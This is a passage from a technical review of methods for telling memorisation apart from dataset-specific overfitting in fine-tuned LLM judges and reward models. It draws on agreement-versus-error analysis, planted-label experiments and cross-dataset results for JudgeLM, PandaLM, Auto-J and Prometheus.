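Reading the 526 items that every copy got wrong is an easy way to find such cues. McCoy and colleagues read examples and found some whose labels were arguably wrong and some that required counting or knowledge of the world. Others contained two sentences that shared many words but were not labelled as following from each other, which fits the word-overlap shortcut. A similar search could start with the items on which all of Huang and colleagues' trained judges depart from the labels in the same direction.

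Researchers with access to the models' weights can look for differences directly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues grouped McCoy's 100 models by whether they could move from one model's weights to another's without passing through models that did much worse on the task. The two groups were essentially the same as those found by sorting the models by their results on the word-overlap items. The models that relied on the shortcut and those that did better had learned separate solutions to the same training task. This method requires models whose weights correspond one to one, so it could be applied to several copies of DeBERTa trained with different seeds, but not to DeBERTa and Vicuna.

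## Testing for overfitting

Close agreement between judges counts against memorisation but does not rule out dataset-specific fit. If a judge memorises accidents in its training labels, they distort its verdicts on new items in ways that depend on its design, its starting weights and the order of its data, so two such judges should disagree more on those items. But every judge trained on a label set can learn a pattern that runs through the whole set. The judges can then agree on almost every new item from the same source, even if the pattern works poorly on items from elsewhere.

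Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, trained ten copies of an image classifier after changing 20% of the labels at random. Agreement on the training pictures rose while the networks were mostly learning correct labels. It fell once they began to memorise the wrong ones, because each network learned a given wrong label at a different time. The researchers also proved, under some assumptions, that agreement within a group of linear regression models falls when overfitting increases in every model.

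After falling, the networks' agreement on training items can rise again once they have all memorised the same wrong labels. A researcher comparing fully trained judges should therefore use items that were not in the training data.

### When disagreement matches the error rate

Even judges that share their labels normally disagree on some new items. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, offer a benchmark for how much. They trained pairs of image classifiers and compared the share of new pictures on which the two disagreed with the share that each got wrong. These are their averages for networks trained on 10,000 pictures:

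| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Two models that are each wrong on about 34% of items could disagree on 0% to 68% of them. In these experiments, the two models disagreed roughly as often as each was wrong, even when they had trained on the same data. Where this holds, a researcher can estimate a model's error without labeling the test items, by training it twice and measuring how often the two resulting models disagree.

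Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if judges trained with different seeds are well calibrated as a group. Suppose a researcher trains many such judges and collects the items on which 80% of them choose A and 20% choose B. The group is calibrated on those items if A is the correct verdict for 80% of them. Two judges drawn at random then disagree on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of the items. The average error rate is also 32%, because a fifth of the judges are wrong on the 80% of items where A is correct, and four-fifths are wrong on the other 20%. If the share choosing A is q instead of 0.8, both rates are 2q(1 − q).

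A shared shortcut violates this condition. If every run learns to prefer the longer answer, all of them will make the same wrong choice whenever the longer answer is worse.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on a new test requires labels, and a researcher who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels in the final version of their paper. Calibration on an earlier test also may not carry over to a new one. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments with 25 image classifiers, calibration worsened as disagreement grew and was worse overall on pictures from a different source. They also found that error rose almost in line with disagreement, so the pattern is real, but they doubt that the proposed calibration measures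 explain it.

Fine-tuned language models can disagree with each other much less often than they are wrong. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT were wrong on about 16% of in-domain items, but two copies disagreed on only 6.9% on average. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on over 90% of in-domain items on all but one task, and agreement was one to two percentage points lower when their pretraining seeds also differed. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) warns that lightly fine-tuned runs from one base model may be too alike for their agreement to predict out-of-domain accuracy. Their similarity depends heavily on whether they differ in the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the data or the subset of data used.

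### Judges that disagree less than they err

Suppose two judges each get 180 of 1,000 two-way choices wrong but disagree with each other on only 50. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 50. Both judges make the same number of errors, so each makes 25 errors alone and shares the other 155.

| | Disagreement | Both wrong, of 1,000 | Share of each judge's errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 29.5% | 32 | 18% |
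| Disagreement equal to error | 18% | 90 | 50% |
| This example | 5% | 155 | 86% |

Memorisation that affects each judge differently can explain at most 25 of a judge's 180 errors. The 155 shared errors need another cause, such as a common bias or wrong test labels. (Memorisation could still cause a few of them, for instance if some test items nearly duplicate mislabelled training items.)

Fresh annotation can help separate these causes. Suppose several people relabel the 155 items and find that the original label was wrong on 120. Each judge then has only 60 errors, or 6%, and the judges still disagree on 5%. That is close to the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, and it means wrong labels caused most of the apparent shared bias. If instead nearly all the original labels were correct, the judges share a real bias. The annotators should also check some items on which the judges matched the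 labels, since those labels can be wrong too.

Huang and colleagues' figures for the JudgeLM test are too coarse for this comparison. Under the earlier assumptions about ties, their two Vicuna judges could have disagreed on anywhere from 5% to 24% of the items.

### Accuracy with and without an item in training

Memorisation is easier to detect by comparing how often each judge matches its own training labels with how often it matches new labels from the same domain. A judge that matches 97% of its training labels and 82% of the new ones has probably memorised some of the training labels. If the figures are 83% and 82%, there is little sign of memorisation. A gap could also appear without memorisation if the new items happen to be harder.

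Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, avoided this problem by comparing results on the same items. They trained 25 reward models on random subsets of the data, chosen so that each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 models but not of the other five. They measured memorisation as the average probability that the 20 models gave to the labelled winner, minus the average that the other five gave it. A pair with averages of 0.90 and 0.85 needed little memorising, while averages of 0.90 and 0.40 would suggest a lot.

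The test for overfitting used two collections of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs of answers. The models judged most pairs well whether or not they had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. Surprisingly, the models showed memorisation on pairs where people had strongly preferred one answer. Training on these pairs raised the models' confidence a great deal, though such pairs should be the easiest to judge without having seen them.

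One collection had answers from 21 chat models, and the reward models learned to recognise the style of the models that people usually preferred. They did badly on new pairs in which a less popular model had won, but much better on pairs of this kind that they had trained on. These judges overfitted in both senses. Their preference for certain models' style is dataset-specific fit, which carries over to new pairs from the same collection, but they had to memorise the exceptions.

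Reward models can also be very sensitive to repeated data. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, says that the developers' reward models collapsed in performance on a second pass over the same data. Huang and colleagues' judges had no comparable collapse, since they still matched 81% to 82% of the labels on the JudgeLM test after three passes. But the published results cover only test items, so they don't show how much the judges memorised.

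### Planting wrong labels

A researcher who can retrain a judge can also plant errors and see whether the judge repeats them:

1. Reverse the labels on 500 of 10,000 training pairs, chosen at random.
2. Train one judge on all 10,000 pairs and a control judge on the 9,500 untouched ones.
3. Ask both judges about the 500 pairs.
4. Count how often each gives the planted verdict.

The control is necessary because an imperfect judge sometimes gives the planted verdict by mistake. If the control gives it on 18% of the pairs, a main judge that gives it on 20% has memorised very little, while one that gives it on 90% has memorised most of the planted labels.

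The result of an overfitting test depends on when training stops. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes a long phase in which BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa ignore most wrong labels before they begin to memorise them. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned arithmetic from data with planted errors, such as 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473. Early in training they gave the correct sum, 5485, although their data never contained it. Later they gave the planted answer but stayed almost perfectly accurate on new sums. A judge can therefore memorise wrong labels without getting worse at judging, so the researcher also needs to measure its accuracy on new items.

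Reward models can stay accurate on new items even when many of their training labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), accuracy stayed about the same until 30% to 40% of the training labels were reversed, though the models became less confident. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model after five passes over data in which half the labels were random. It scored 75.7% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 84.3% without the added noise.

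Random label errors may be unusually easy for a judge to resist. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated label errors in a task where models find names in text. The models began memorising the real errors immediately but the simulated ones only much later. Real annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern, so a judge that resists randomly reversed labels may still learn those mistakes. Planting errors that annotators have actually made would be a better test, where a researcher has a record of them.

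For a released judge whose training data are unavailable, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) suggests a less direct test. The researcher gives new items random labels, trains the model on them and measures how quickly it fits them. In the paper's experiments, networks that were more accurate on new data tended to take longer to fit the random labels. The test measures how easily a model memorises rather than how much it has already memorised.

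### Agreement inside and outside the training domain

To test for dataset-specific fit, the researcher compares judges on in-domain and out-of-domain items. Agreement and accuracy are both needed:

| In-domain agreement | Out-of-domain agreement | Out-of-domain accuracy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The judges learned rules that carry over |
| High | High | Low | The judges share a rule or bias that fails outside the dataset |
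| High | Low | Low for at least one judge | The judges fitted the dataset with different rules |
| Low | Any | Any | Memorisation, or labels that leave the rule unsettled |

The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained fit the third row. They had similar in-domain accuracy, but their rankings agreed less as further training moved the answers away from the original data. The labels did not fully determine how to judge unfamiliar answers, and the earlier comparison of pretraining runs suggests that each model's judgments of them depended partly on its pretraining.

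Accuracy may be lower on the second set only because its items are harder or have worse labels. A judge that trained on neither set, such as the untrained base model or a prompted judge, shows how much of a drop to expect without overfitting.

### Huang and colleagues' judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the four released judges on one another's tests, but did not measure agreement between judges out of domain. The table gives the percentage of labels matched, except in the last column, which gives Pearson correlations. Figures in brackets are for Prometheus scoring each answer separately.

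| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test, training rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58 (54.24) | 29.03 (45.25) | 16.2 (47.8) | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

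JudgeLM scores 14.2 points lower on PandaLM's test than on its own. Much of this drop probably comes from the test rather than from overfitting, because GPT-4, which was trained on neither dataset, also scores 8.5 points lower on PandaLM's test than on JudgeLM's.

Comparing judges on a single test is more informative. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM scores within 0.8 points of PandaLM, and Auto-J scores 3.2 points higher than PandaLM. JudgeLM's F1 is higher than PandaLM's, at 65.18 against 60.95. If these judges had learned only the quirks of their own datasets, PandaLM should have had a clear advantage.

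PandaLM may simply be a weak judge. Huang and colleagues trained a Vicuna judge on PandaLM's labels to write its verdicts, and it matched 72.37% of PandaLM's test labels, 4.2 points more than JudgeLM. In another experiment, they closed that gap by retraining a JudgeLM-style judge to give scores without explanations, which matched 72.67%.

The results in the other direction support the overfitting claim more strongly. On the JudgeLM test, Auto-J is 4.6 points behind JudgeLM, and PandaLM is 16 points behind. However, PandaLM has a different base model and learned from the verdicts of GPT-3.5, which reached only 72.57%.

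The largest losses come when a judge has to use another format. Prometheus matched only 24.58% of the labels on the JudgeLM test, while choosing at random among A, B and tie would match a third, so it probably had trouble with the format itself. Even when it scored each answer separately, it was 28 points behind JudgeLM. Ties may account for some of that gap, because Prometheus uses only five scores and will often give both answers the same one.

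JudgeLM and PandaLM had similar trouble scoring single answers. Their scores had correlations of about 0.4 with the Prometheus labels, while Auto-J, which was trained on both single answers and pairs, reached 0.614. The wording of the task also matters, since JudgeLM reached 0.649 in the earlier version that gave it a reference answer.

These results support the claim that the judges had overfitted to their answer format. The evidence that they had also overfitted to the particular questions, answers and labels is mixed. Format can't explain all their failures, since the pairwise judges also failed on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

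### Judges that ignore a changed prompt

A judge that has always seen one prompt has no reason to learn to read it. Huang and colleagues tested for this by changing the instructions, and for several changes the judges' accuracy barely moved:

| Judge and test | Usual prompt | Changed prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, JudgeLM test | 82.39 | 81.68 | Reason first |
| JudgeLM, PandaLM test | 68.17 | 68.03 | Reason first |
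| PandaLM, PandaLM test | 68.97 | 68.03 | Reason first |
| PandaLM, PandaLM test | 68.97 | 68.97 | Worked examples |
| Auto-J, false claims in answers | 59.60 | 58.30 | Judge factual accuracy |
| Auto-J, toxic messages | 87.70 | 87.40 | Judge toxicity |

These results fit Huang and colleagues' view that the judges can no longer follow instructions, but the exceptions described earlier are large. Worked examples made JudgeLM much worse, and a prompt about safety improved Auto-J.

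A judge can also be equally accurate under two prompts but give different verdicts. Auto-J's verdicts on false claims could differ between the two prompts on anywhere from 1.3% to 82% of the items. The researchers turned its scores into yes-or-no verdicts by searching for a suitable threshold. If they searched separately for each prompt, they would have hidden any change that raised or lowered all the scores together.

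GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test rose by only 1.3 points when it reasoned first, so a small change in accuracy isn't unique to fine-tuned judges. Stronger evidence of overfitting is that JudgeLM and PandaLM didn't write any reasoning when prompted to. To test whether the new prompt affects verdicts, a researcher could run a judge twice with its usual prompt and once with the new one, then compare the verdicts item by item. The new prompt has no effect if it changes no more verdicts than a repeat run does.

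### Newer answers and unseen questions

In a 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations paper, Singh and colleagues kept the format fixed and changed the answers or the questions. They divided nine answer-writing models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The correct and incorrect answers in each pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style.

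The researchers trained judges from three base models on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a judge to imitate correct judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour correct judgments over incorrect ones, and a combination. A judge had to choose correctly in both orders to score a point, so guessing would earn 25%. These are the Singh and colleagues results for the combined method, in percent, on questions that the judges hadn't seen in training:

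| Base model | Untrained, older answers | Untrained, newer answers | Trained on older, older answers | Trained on older, newer answers | Trained on newer, newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Across all three methods, judges trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones, an average drop of 3.6 points. The untrained base models also scored 3.5 points lower on average. The drop alone is therefore poor evidence of overfitting, because newer answers seem to be harder to judge even for untrained models.

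Retraining gives clearer evidence of overfitting. Judges trained on newer answers did better on newer answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. On older answers they scored 1.1 points lower on average, so the newer answers were not simply better training material. Part of what the judges learned was specific to the group of models whose answers they had trained on.

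The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Judges trained on older answers lost at most 1.8 points on newer ones, and retraining raised scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Scores fell further on new questions. On the mathematics problems, the trained judges scored an average of 4.9 points lower on unseen questions than on new answers to training questions. Mistral-24B with the combined method fell the most, by 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%. The untrained models' scores changed by no more than 1.7 points, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. The trained judges had probably remembered something about the training questions, such as their correct answers, which would help them judge any new attempt. This is closer to memorisation than to dataset-specific fit, and a test that reused training questions with new answers wouldn't detect it.

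As a quicker alternative to full retraining, Singh and colleagues also took judges trained with DPO on older answers and trained them briefly on newer ones. With the settings they chose for their main results, this raised scores on unseen questions by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral, and all three judges remained about four points behind those trained on newer answers from the start. These scores don't support their conclusion that, for two of the three base models, the extra training largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch.
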